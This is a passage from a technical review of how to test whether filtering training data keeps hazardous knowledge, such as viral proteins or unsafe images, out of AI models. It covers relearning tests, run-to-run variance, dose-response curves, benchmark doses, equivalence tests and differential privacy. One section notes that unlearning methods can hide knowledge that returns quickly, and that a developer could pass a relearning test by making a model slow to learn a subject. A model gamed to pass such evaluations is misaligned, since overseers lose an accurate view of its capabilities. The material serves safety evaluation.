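The protein model could be taught about viral proteins for $79 because it had already learned a great deal about proteins in general and the missing sequences were easy to find. Any capable model can learn a new subject from good examples, so the low cost doesn't mean this one had hidden knowledge of viruses. Its training data contained no known viral proteins and none of their close relatives, which made it about as near to a zero-dose control as the researchers could get.

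Fast relearning is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the model relearns faster than a zero-dose control. Suppose an unfiltered baseline has a loss of 2.0 on medical text, and a filtered model reaches the same loss after 100,000 tokens of further training. If the control also needs 100,000 tokens, the filtered model relearned no faster. If the control needs 400,000, the filtered model needed three quarters fewer tokens, probably because it had already learned from documents that the filter missed.

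Some of that head start may already be visible before the extra training. If the filtered model starts at a loss of 2.5 and the control at 2.6, researchers can compare them from the point where the control also reaches 2.5. If their losses then fall at the same rate, the initial loss already reflected the difference. If the filtered model still improves faster, its weights probably contain knowledge that the initial loss did not reflect.

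Rathi and Radford saw a clear case of such a head start with RMU, a method for removing knowledge from a model after pretraining. RMU trains the model to make its internal representations of target text nearly random. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so it appeared to have the least medical knowledge. But its loss fell steeply almost as soon as further training began, and it caught up with the unfiltered baseline on one-thirteenth as many tokens as the best token-filtered model needed. It needed two-thirds as many as the document-filtered model, whose filter had left more medical text in the training data.

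These comparisons show that RMU hides knowledge that filtering keeps out. The filtered models may still have some hidden knowledge, though less than the RMU models, from documents that the filter missed. Only a zero-dose control, a model trained on none of those documents, could rule this out.

### Slow relearning is not proof of ignorance

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, makes relearning much slower. It trains a model on a filtered corpus, but after every 50 ordinary steps it takes one step on medical documents that the filter removed. That step adjusts the weights in the opposite direction to normal training, which makes the medical text less probable. The table compares models with about a billion weights. The middle column shows the increase in loss on the correct answers to medical questions, relative to an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers each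 model had to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Method | Increase in loss on medical answers | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 4.09 | 2,090,000 |

The RMU model's answers showed the least medical knowledge, yet it caught up after only 150,000 tokens. The DETER model's answers were slightly better, but to catch up it needed about 20 times as much medical text as the model with document filtering alone. In the smallest models, with 113 million weights, DETER only tripled the number of tokens needed.

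The DETER model can't simply have the least medical knowledge of the four, because it had processed thousands of medical documents that the document-filtered model never saw, although the training pushed it away from predicting them. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether it relearned slowly because it retained less medical knowledge or because its weights organised that knowledge differently. It might even relearn more slowly than a model that never trained on any medical text. If slow relearning counted as proof that a model lacked knowledge of a subject, developers could pass the test by making the model bad at learning that subject, however much knowledge it retained. Slow relearning is still a useful safeguard, since anyone who wants to restore the knowledge has to train the model for longer.

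The target score also matters. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues report resistance for up to 300 million. The two studies used different tests, as well as different models, subjects and settings. Learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers lowers a model's loss on other medical papers, but answering questions about hazardous biology requires particular facts.

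Even for a single model, the amount of training needed for recovery depends on what counts as recovery. Maiwald and colleagues' largest model regained its ability to predict the effects of viral mutations with roughly a third of the computing power it needed to regain its ability to predict viral sequences. Recovery also varied by type of virus. In models with 650 million weights, predictions for influenza A had fully recovered by the first check, after 500 steps. Predictions for viruses that infect bacteria, together with unclassified viruses, took at least seven times as much training to recover. An average over all viruses would therefore overstate the training needed to restore predictions for influenza A.

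Training on permitted text isn't a perfect test for hidden knowledge either, because it may teach the model how to do the task. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. It must have become better at predicting mutations in general, because it had never trained on viral proteins and so had no hidden knowledge of them to recover. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, and the gap between the two models afterward was only about a fifth smaller than before.

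A stricter relearning test would use facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the arbitrary details in the invented biographies. Researchers would train the model on half of the facts and test it on the other half. The new training text wouldn't contain the tested answers, so any improvement would come from what the model retained from its original training or from learning to handle the format. A zero-dose control given the same training and test would show how much came from the format.

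Relearning tests might also detect small doses that ordinary tests miss. In the biography experiments, models below the threshold had at least learned which cities and universities appeared in the text, so they might learn to match these to people faster than a model that had never seen a biography. To find out, researchers would have to run the same relearning test on models with several known doses, including zero, and plot the number of tokens needed against the dose. O'Brien and colleagues, Maiwald and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi all compared different filters or methods instead, so their results don't show how relearning speed changes as the last target documents are removed.

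## Variation between training runs and the fitting of curves

Even on a well-chosen test, two models trained at the same dose get different scores. Most dose-response experiments have only one or two models at each dose, so a bump in the curve may come from the dose or from random variation between runs. If the experiment also tests only a few doses, a threshold and a steep smooth curve can fit the results about equally well.

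### Where the noise comes from

Chance affects a score in two ways besides the seed. The test contains only some of the questions that researchers could have asked. And when a filter misses some of the target documents, chance partly determines which ones remain.

Repeating the training with new seeds doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images, makes this point about its own repeated runs and treats the choice of questions as the main source of uncertainty. In other cases the seed matters more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores on a 1,000-question test varied about twice as much between fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed as the usual margin of error for the questions would suggest. The researchers had previously compared single runs, and they acknowledge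 that they had reported differences too small for their measurements to resolve.

Suppose that researchers train R models at one dose, each with a new seed and a new random selection of residual documents, and give them all the same questions. If the models tend to get the same questions right, the variance of their average score is roughly

(s² + m²) ÷ R + t²,

where s, m and t are the standard deviations due to the seed, the selection of documents and the choice of questions. With s = 1 point, m = 0.5 and t = 1.4, a single run has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the average of ten runs still has one of 1.4. Only more questions would reduce it much further. However, if researchers give the same questions to models at two doses, much of this error cancels out, because a hard question is usually hard for both.

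There is little evidence on how large m is. A calculation suggests that it matters most for individual facts. If 200 documents state a fact and a filter misses 1% of documents at random, two remain on average, but there is a 13% chance that none remain and a 5% chance that five or more do. A model that needs five documents to learn the fact would learn it in about one case in 20. This variation averages out over thousands of facts, but a developer may be worried about one fact in particular. To measure m, researchers would have to draw several selections of the same size and train models with several seeds on each.

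### How much the seed changes a model

Average scores on broad tests are often stable across training runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across seeds for 48 of the 50 models. In the other two, both of the largest size, the training loss suddenly spiked and performance dropped. If a researcher trained one model per dose and got a run like this, the curve would dip for a reason unrelated to the dose.

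Models with similar scores can give different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it is for random guesses on a four-option test, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same option on 62.5% of the questions. Some of the disagreement probably came from guessing, because these models were small. But the seed may also affect which facts a model learns from the residual documents, even if the total hardly changes.

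How much scores vary between training runs depends on the test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score over several tasks varied by 0.5 points across three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, while the score on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight 1.3-billion-parameter models differed greatly in accuracy on some standard tests, even when the researchers kept the order of the data fixed and changed only the initial weights.

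Fixing part of the randomness removes little of the noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives the standard deviation of the loss over five runs as 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. A small early difference seems to be enough to produce most of the variation.

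Training a large model with many seeds takes a lot of compute, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the variation from how much the score changes between the last few saved versions of a single run. This estimate may be too low for filtering experiments. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their image generator for twice the usual time at a dose of 0.6%, its unsafe share stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% throughout the second half, whereas their models at a dose of 0% differed by almost five points between seeds. Saved versions of one run also can't reveal a capability that the model learns only in other runs.

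### Repeated runs in the image study

Friedrich and colleagues compared two seeds at doses of 0%, 1.2% and 9.6%. The seeds differed by 4.7 to 4.9 percentage points a quarter of the way through training, but by no more than 0.4 points at the end. At the quarter-way stage, going from a dose of 0% to 1.2% changed the response by at most 0.2 points, far less than changing the seed did. Because the difference between seeds was almost the same at all three doses, comparing doses within one seed would have removed most of it.

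The close agreement at the end was partly luck. Each rate came from 4,000 pictures and had a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the measured rates of two identical models could easily have differed by more than 0.4 points.

A larger set of repeats shows much more variation. Friedrich and colleagues trained models with five seeds at 0% and five at 1.2%, and had each model generate the full set of 10,000 pictures five times.

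| Unsafe pictures in the corpus | Average unsafe share for each of the five models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5%, 17.2%, 18.4%, 19.1%, 19.3% | 2.0 points |
| 1.2% | 21.6%, 21.6%, 21.8%, 21.9%, 22.0% | 0.2 points |

The published table of these results probably contains a copying error, because at both doses its first row is identical to its first column. Leaving out that row and column hardly changes the standard deviations.

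The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 16.7% to 18.8% for the average at 0%. This treats the 25 measurements as independent, although they came from only five models. Counting each model as one observation gives a wider interval, about 15.3% to 20.1%. This is still clearly below 21.8%, so the conclusion still holds that the first 1.2% of unsafe pictures raises the response.

The size of the rise is less certain. If the researchers had trained only one of the five zero-dose models, they could have measured a rise of anywhere from 2.5 to 7.3 points. Every calculation of retained knowledge subtracts the floor, so an error in the floor shifts the whole curve.

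The biography experiments by Gu and colleagues had the opposite pattern, with almost no variation between seeds below the threshold, presumably because models that have learned nothing all score about the same. Ordinary curve fitting assumes equal noise at every dose, but the noise varied with dose in both studies. Researchers with enough runs to estimate the noise at each dose can give the noisier doses less weight.

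### How many runs are enough

Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and that researchers compare the averages of R runs at each of two doses. The difference between the averages has a standard error of s × √(2 ÷ R). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors:

smallest reliably detectable difference = 2.8 × s × √(2 ÷ R).

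With s = 1 point and three runs per dose, the difference is 2.3 points. The formula uses a normal approximation and assumes that the researchers already know s. If they have to estimate s from the same six runs, the difference must be about 3 points.

A separate problem arises when only some runs learn a capability. If each run has a 20% chance of learning it, the probability that none of R runs learns it is 0.8ᴿ, which is 51% for three runs. If none of the R runs learned the capability, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would is 1 − 0.05^(1/R), shown in the last column of the table.

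| Runs per dose | Smallest difference detected, for s = 1 point | Chance of missing a capability learned in 20% of runs | Upper bound if no run learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 2.3 points | 51% | 63% |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 1% | 14% |

If a capability doesn't appear in any of three training runs, it could still appear in more than half of all runs. Researchers would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a capability that appears in a fifth of all runs.

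Large effects can be detected with fewer training runs. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by training five models on each resulting corpus. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004. Every model trained on one corpus scored higher than every model trained on the other.

### Capabilities that only some runs learn

This problem occurs in real models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes an experiment on 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights. Each copy had its last layer replaced with different random weights and was then trained on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions in the style of the MMLU exam. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still near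 0% and the other at 25% or above. At shares above 20%, all 80 scored around or above the level of random guessing.

If the researchers had trained only one copy at each share, they would have seen a jump, but whether it came before or after 10% would have depended on chance. The experiment mainly involved learning an answer format, and the copies shared most of their initial weights, so it doesn't show how often runs split over factual knowledge. A larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, learned the format in every run at 10%, and its runs split at lower shares instead.

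A higher dose doesn't always make training runs produce the same result. In another experiment, 80 small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. Even when all of them favoured the correct rule, some models learned the wrong one.

Averaging all-or-nothing runs produces a smooth curve. Suppose that a model scores 25% if it hasn't learned a subject and 75% if it has, and that P is the share of runs that learn it at a given dose. The average score is

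25 + 50 × P.

| Target documents left in | Runs that learn the subject | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 26% | 7 points |
| 0.1% | 20% | 35% | 20 points |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| 10% | 80% | 65% | 20 points |
| 100% | 98% | 74% | 7 points |

The average score climbs steadily with dose, although no model scores between 25% and 75%. A developer who trains one model at a dose of 0.1% will get one with all of the knowledge or none of it, rather than a fifth of it, and the average shows only how likely each outcome is. Researchers should therefore plot every run as well as the average.

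The standard deviation can also show whether each run learns either almost everything or nothing. In the biography experiments, average accuracy was 27.5% when biographies made up 35% of the data. If some models had known nearly every biography and the rest none, their scores would have differed by tens of points. The standard deviation was only 2.8 points, so each model had learned a similar fraction of the biographies, and the steep rise in average accuracy came from each model learning more.

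### Formulas for the curve

Researchers summarise a dose-response curve by choosing a formula and finding the parameters that bring it closest to the data. In the table, d is the dose and f is the floor.

| Model | Response at dose d | Parameters | Shape near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | f + b × d | f, b | straight |
| Log-linear | f + b × ln(1 + d ÷ c) | f, b, c | straight well below c, then flattening |
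| Hill | f + E × dⁿ ÷ (Kⁿ + dⁿ) | f, E, K, n | depends on n |
| Flat, then rising | f up to T, then f + b × (d − T) | f, b, T | flat |

A pure logarithm is undefined at a dose of zero, so the log-linear formula needs the extra constant c. At doses well above c, every tenfold increase in dose adds the same amount.

The Hill formula comes from biochemistry. E is the largest possible rise above the floor, and K is the dose that produces half of it. At very low doses the rise is close to E × (d ÷ K)ⁿ, so n determines the curve's shape when only a few target documents remain. If n is less than 1, the curve is steepest at zero. If n is 1, it starts as a straight line, and if n is greater than 1, it starts flat and becomes S-shaped. A Hill curve with a large n looks almost the same as a curve with a threshold.

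The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the curve) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the overall average).

An extra parameter can only raise R² or leave it the same, so a high R² doesn't prove that a more flexible formula is right. One remedy is the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter. With n data points, k parameters and a sum of squared distances S, it equals n × ln(S ÷ n) + 2k, and lower is better. With only a few points, the penalty has to be much larger.

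A more direct test is to leave out one dose, fit each formula to the others, and see which predicts the missing result best. Researchers can also check whether a curve misses the average at each dose by more than the scatter between runs at that dose would explain. If it doesn't, the data don't rule the curve out. To test for a threshold, they can fit the flat-then-rising formula twice, once with T free and once with T fixed at zero. Unless the free version fits clearly better, the data provide no evidence of a threshold.

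### The Hill curve in the image study

Friedrich and colleagues fitted a Hill curve to the results from their seven main corpora. The curve has a floor of 16.6%, a maximum rise of 10.6 points, a half-effect dose of 1.2% and a steepness n of 1.16. They report an R² of 0.94 for this fit, compared with 0.70 for a straight line, 0.87 for a log-linear curve and 0.88 for a square-root curve.

The seven corpora have only four distinct doses, and the Hill formula has four parameters, so the curve can pass through the average response at each dose as long as the averages rise and level off in an ordinary way. The four averages are 16.6%, 21.9%, 25.5% and 26.3%, and the fitted curve matches them to one decimal place. The remaining 6% of the variation is between corpora with the same dose but different sizes. No formula based on dose alone could get an R² above 0.94 with these data, so an R² of 0.94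 is no evidence for this particular shape.

Simpler curves can't be ruled out at the 5% level. Comparing each curve's misses with the scatter between corpora at the same dose gives a p-value of about 0.3 for the square-root curve and 0.08 for the straight line. Much of the scatter comes from the corpus of 100,000 pictures, which may have been too small to be comparable. Without that corpus, the p-values fall to about 0.12 for the square-root curve and 0.03 for the straight line, so only the straight line is ruled out.

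The parameters also depend on which corpora the fit includes. Fitting only the four corpora of about eight million pictures raises the Hill curve's steepness from 1.16 to about 1.6 and its half-effect dose from 1.2% to 1.6%. Friedrich and colleagues note that 1.2% is also the natural share of unsafe pictures in their data and conclude that unfiltered data already produces half of the maximum effect, but this may just be a product of the fit.

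These differences matter most at the low doses that remain after good filtering. If 0.012% of the pictures are unsafe, the square-root curve predicts a rise of 0.3 points above its floor, the published Hill curve 0.05 points, and the Hill curve for the four large corpora 0.004 points. The highest prediction is almost 80 times the lowest, and the experiment has no data near that dose to show which curve is most accurate.

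The researchers also fitted the curve to six corpora and used it to predict 26.3% for a seventh, which they trained a model on later. They give the measured value as 26.4% in one place and 26.2% in another, both very close to the prediction. But the seventh corpus had a dose of 9.6%, the same as one of the first six. The result therefore confirms that a smaller corpus with the same share of unsafe pictures gives the same response, but it doesn't test the shape of the curve between doses.

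The later model trained at a dose of 0.6% is a better test, because the fit didn't include that dose. The published curve predicts

16.6 + 10.6 × 0.6^1.16 ÷ (1.2^1.16 + 0.6^1.16) = 19.9%.

The measured rate was 18.4%, but it was measured on only 4,000 of the 10,000 prompts. At the three other doses tested on this subset, the rates were between 0.6 and 1.0 points lower than on all 10,000 prompts. Subtracting the average difference of 0.9 points lowers the prediction to 19.0%, which is 0.6 points above the measured rate. This gap is about one standard error, so the curve passes the test.

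Other curves pass it too. In the next table, every curve goes through the rates measured on the subset itself (15.6% at a dose of 0% and 20.0% at 1.2%), so the adjustment isn't needed.

| Curve between 0% and 1.2% | Predicted rate at 0.6% |
|---|---|
| Flat up to 0.6%, then rising | 15.6% |
| Hill, four large corpora only | 17.6% |
| Straight line | 17.8% |
| Published Hill curve | 18.3% |
| Square root | 18.7% |
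| Measured | 18.4% |

The measurement has a standard error of 0.6 points, so it is evidence against a threshold as high as 0.6% but can't distinguish between the other four. It is also compatible with a threshold at 0.1% followed by a straight line, which would predict 17.6%. The evidence against a threshold at 0.6% is weaker than the standard error suggests, because only one model was trained at that dose and the rates at 0% varied between seeds with a standard deviation of two points in the larger set of repeats.

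### A design that could find a threshold

Researchers need many low doses to distinguish a threshold from a steep smooth curve. Equal steps such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% give almost no measurements at the low doses, where the curves differ. Logarithmic steps would be better, such as 0.001%, 0.003%, 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% of the target documents. For a subject with 4 million documents, the lowest dose is 40 documents.

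Suppose the unfiltered baseline scores 50 points above the floor. The table shows the rise above the floor for an invented curve with a threshold at 1% and for the two smooth curves compared earlier, which look almost identical at a dose of 10%.

| Target documents left in | Threshold at 1% | Ever steeper towards zero | Almost straight near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0 | 2.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 5.0 | 0.05 |
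| 0.1% | 0 | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0 | 15.8 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 25 | 28.1 | 27.5 |

Every low dose is compared with the same zero-dose average, so extra runs at zero improve all the comparisons at once. A common rule is to give the control √k times as many runs as each of the k doses. With nine doses and five runs at each, that means 15 zero-dose runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the smallest reliably detectable rise is

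2.8 × √(1/5 + 1/15) = 1.4 points,

compared with 1.8 points if there were only five runs at zero. The researchers would then detect the steepest curve at every dose in the table. They would detect the almost straight curve at 1% but not at 0.1%, where it rises by only half a point. Detecting that would take more than 50 runs at that dose and as many at zero. This design can therefore tell a threshold from a steep curve, but no affordable number of runs can tell it from a curve that is already very close to the floor.

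Each run should have its own selection of residual documents, so that the results don't depend on a single draw. Using the same set of seeds at every dose may also reduce the noise. In the runs with 3 billion weights, the baseline score varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the gain from the method under study varied by only 0.2 points when the researchers compared models with the same seed. Small differences were found to cause most of the variation, which suggests that sharing seeds won't always help, but trying it takes no extra effort.

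With five runs per dose, researchers would often miss a capability that only a fifth of runs learn. But if the chance of learning it is about the same at the five lowest doses, the chance that none of the 25 runs there learns it is less than 1%. If the runs at some doses split into those that learn the capability and those that don't, the researchers can add more runs at those doses. They should choose the formulas for the curves before seeing the results, and leave one low dose out of the fit so they can compare the curve's prediction with the result at that dose.

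With five unfiltered baselines, the design needs 65 models. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million weights in about eight hours on eight graphics chips, or 64 chip-hours, so 65 such models would take about 4,200 chip-hours. The original experiments in the image study took about 3,400, on faster chips. A model with 410 million weights takes 256 chip-hours, and the whole design would take about 16,600, so researchers would probably have to look for a threshold in small models first.

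## Whether a nonzero residual level can support a claim of ignorance

Developers have to describe a filtered model long before anyone can train 65 copies of it to find the shape of its curve. They know their filter probably missed some target documents, but they would still like to say the model lacks the knowledge. Whether they can say so depends a good deal on what they mean by "lacks the knowledge."

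### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The strongest claim is that the model knows nothing about the subject. No experiment could establish this, because no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains. The claim is also usually false, since even a zero-dose control learns something about the subject from related text.

A developer might claim instead that the model scores at chance. This claim needs only a test score, but it depends as much on the test as on the model. A model that scores at chance on 1,000 four-option questions may still know about 3% of the answers. The claim can also be false when the filter has worked perfectly, because a zero-dose control may score above chance.

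A more useful claim is that the model is no more capable in the subject than a zero-dose control, within a stated margin. For example, a developer might say that the model scores at most two percentage points higher on a virology test than a model trained on no virology papers. To show this directly, the developer needs a control of the same size, several seeds of each model, and a test on which the unfiltered baseline does clearly better than the control. They also have to choose the margin before seeing the results. A developer who can't afford a full-size control has to infer the difference from a dose-response curve.

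The narrowest claim is that the model lacks a listed set of facts, say 50 steps or quantities that experts consider dangerous. The developer can test this with free-response questions about each fact, worded in several ways and asked many times. If the model fails to produce a fact in 100 independent attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on its chance per attempt. At that rate, another 100 attempts would give about three right answers, which the user would have to recognise among 97 wrong ones. A list also lets the developer search the whole corpus for each fact, which is much easier than searching for everything about a subject. But the claim doesn't cover facts the experts left out, and publishing the list would be dangerous, so outsiders may have to take it on trust.

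One of these claims can be true of a model while another is false. On a four-option test of 1,000 questions, a lead of two percentage points over the control corresponds to about 27 answers that the model can give without guessing and the control can't. Some of those 27 could be on the list of 50.

### The highest dose without an observed effect

Toxicologists have long summarised animal studies with the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in a study at which researchers found no evidence of harm. A developer could copy the method by training models at several doses and finding the highest dose at which the models don't differ significantly from zero-dose controls. Any residual level below that dose would then count as harmless.

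Many toxicologists now prefer the benchmark dose approach to the NOAEL. Writing for the European Food Safety Authority in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) point out that a NOAEL is only a dose whose effect was too small for that study to detect. Small or imprecise studies therefore tend to give higher NOAELs. If a study finds no significant effect at any dose, its NOAEL is the highest dose tested. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an animal develops a tumour, the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10%.

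In the image experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, the NOAEL depends heavily on the choice and number of test prompts. Under ordinary prompts, unsafe training pictures caused no significant rise in unsafe outputs at any dose, so the NOAEL would be 9.6%, or 829,000 unsafe pictures. Under the 4,000 mostly adversarial prompts used to test the 0.6% model, even that dose had a significant effect. If the same rates had come from only 500 prompts, neither 0.6% nor 1.2% would have differed significantly from the zero-dose control, and the NOAEL would have been 1.2%. A developer who wanted a high safe dose would therefore have an incentive to run a less sensitive experiment.

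A NOAEL would be less misleading if it were reported with the largest effect consistent with the data. With 500 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the rise at a dose of 1.2% would have been about eight percentage points, which few people would call harmless.

### The benchmark dose

The European guidance recommends that researchers first choose a small change that would still matter, called the benchmark response. They then fit a dose-response curve and find the dose that produces this change, called the benchmark dose. Finally, they calculate an uncertainty range for that dose and use its lower end as their reference point. Below this point, the change is likely to be smaller than the benchmark response, where "likely" usually means a probability of 95%.

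This reverses the incentive, because a poor experiment produces a lower reference dose. Noisy data widen the range and push its lower end down. More and colleagues also recommend averaging over many curves instead of choosing one, because nobody knows which formula is right.

The choice of curve matters greatly for the image experiment. Suppose the benchmark response is a rise of one percentage point in unsafe outputs.

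| Curve | Dose that causes a one-point rise |
|---|---|
| Hill, four large corpora only | 0.4% |
| Published Hill curve | 0.17% |
| Square root | 0.12% |
| Fourth root, through the results at 0% and 1.2% | 0.005% |

The fourth-root curve has the same form as the steepest curve in the earlier table of four shapes. It predicts lower rates than were measured at doses of 5% and 9.6%, so it is more a pessimistic guess about low doses than a serious fit. But it can't be dismissed at low doses, because it predicts 19.3% unsafe outputs at a dose of 0.6%, where the measured rate was 18.4% with a standard error of 0.6 points. The total also combines different categories, and one that rises very early, as nudity did, could make the total curve steep near zero even if others rise later.

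All four doses in the table are below 0.6%, the experiment's lowest nonzero dose. A benchmark response of three points would avoid the extrapolation, because the measured rise was 2.7 points at 0.6% and 4.4 points at 1.2%. The developer would then have to argue that a three-point rise is acceptable. Researchers need data at very low doses to support a claim about a very small effect, and averaging over curves can't replace that data.

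Toxicologists usually divide the reference dose by further factors, because people differ from laboratory animals and from one another. The obvious factor for language models would be size, since the biography experiments suggest that a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer. When a substance has several harmful effects, toxicologists often use the one with the lowest reference dose. A developer with a virology test, a cloze test and a relearning test could likewise rely on whichever shows an effect at the lowest number of residual documents.

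### Equivalence tests

If the developer has trained zero-dose controls, they can compare the models directly with an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference is big enough to matter unless there is evidence that it isn't. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it assumes that there is no difference and can only provide evidence against that. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, complains that researchers often take a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent.

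The usual procedure is a pair of one-sided tests, and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the logic. Researchers first set a range of differences too small to matter in practice. They then test two hypotheses, that the true difference lies above the range and that it lies below. If the data contradict both, the difference probably lies inside the range.

Suppose that a developer trains five filtered models and five zero-dose controls, and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The filtered models score 0.4 points higher on average, and the developer has set a margin of two points. The standard error of the difference is

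1 × √(2 ÷ 5) = 0.63 points.

The measured difference is (2 − 0.4) ÷ 0.63 = 2.5 standard errors below the upper limit and (0.4 + 2) ÷ 0.63 = 3.8 above the lower one. With ten models, each distance must be at least 1.86 standard errors, so the models pass. With a margin of one point they would fail, because the measured difference of 0.4 would be less than one standard error below the upper limit. An ordinary test would find no significant difference with either margin.

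For a claim of ignorance, only the upper limit matters, because the concern is that the filtered model knows more than the control. The lower limit is still a useful check. A filtered model that scores much worse than a model trained on no target documents has probably been damaged in some other way, and its low score may not reflect a lack of knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues used the procedure in their protein study to show that removing viral proteins had not harmed predictions about other proteins. On 3,000 non-viral sequences, the change in loss was equivalent to zero within 0.02 nats, the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms. A change of that size means the probability of the right letter typically shifts by about 2% of its value. The test doesn't show that the models lacked knowledge of viruses, because it included no viral sequences.

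Applying the same margin to viral proteins would have given a different result. The largest model trained without viral proteins, but with their close relatives, had a loss on viral sequences 0.086 nats lower than the model trained without either. If the second model is the zero-dose control, the difference is more than four times the margin. Each model was trained only once, so neither comparison accounts for variation between seeds.

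The same study shows how a significance test can also mislead in the other direction. Removing viral proteins raised the largest model's precision on contacts within non-viral proteins by 0.6 percentage points. The difference was highly significant, but the two models would count as equivalent under a margin of one percentage point.

Choosing the margin is the hardest part. Doctors who measure back pain on a 100-millimetre scale can use a margin of nine millimetres. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that patients begin to say they feel slightly better when their pain changes by that amount. There is no comparable figure for dangerous knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects the scores of protein models to biological risk. A developer can show that a filtered model is within two points of a control, but can't say with much confidence what two points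 would let someone do.

### Private training

The approaches so far all rely on measuring the model. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much the model can depend on any small piece of its training data. Researchers developed it to protect personal information, but the limit also applies to a residual document.

The program that trains the model changes in two ways. At each step it caps the size of the adjustment that any one piece of text can cause, and it adds random noise to the total. The noise hides whether a particular piece was there. For any result that training might produce, such as a model that answers a certain question correctly, the guarantee is

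P(result with the text) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ,

where ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are two numbers that depend on the amount of noise. The probabilities cover all the random choices in training. Smaller values of ε and δ mean that the text can have less influence.

Google trained a language model with a billion weights this way. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) give an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 in ten billion. The guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, about the length of a two-page article. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one sequence can multiply the probability of any result by at most 7.4, apart from the tiny δ. In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially hasn't learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence.

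The guarantee weakens quickly when several sequences state the same fact. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) cites a general rule that, for k sequences together, raises the limit from ε to kε and δ to k × e^(kε) × δ. In the table, a model trained without any of the sequences is assumed to answer a question correctly once in 100,000 tries.

| Sequences that state the fact | Largest possible factor | Highest possible chance of a right answer |
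|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.007% |
| 2 | 55 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 2,981 | 3% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 22% |
| 6 | 162,755 | 100% |

With six sequences, the rule allows the model perfect recall of the fact. With 11, the second term in the formula exceeds 1, so the rule no longer sets a limit.

One residual document can count as several sequences. Google sampled some documents in VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence, so a single page sampled seven times is beyond the range of the table.

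The real influence of a few sequences may be far smaller than these limits, because the general rule allows for the worst case under any private method. Each step of VaultGemma's training used about 518,000 sequences drawn at random from billions, so two copies of a page would rarely appear in the same step. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (2024) shows how to calculate tighter limits for this kind of training. The VaultGemma technical report states only the guarantee for single sequences, so a developer who wanted to rely on this argument would first have to do that calculation.

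Tests of the finished model agree with the mathematics. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data, and it didn't complete any of them from memory. Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which is twice the size and was trained without differential privacy. With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma's share rose to 9.8%. The researchers couldn't check how often the passages occur in Google's training data, where some may be much more common than in the Pile.

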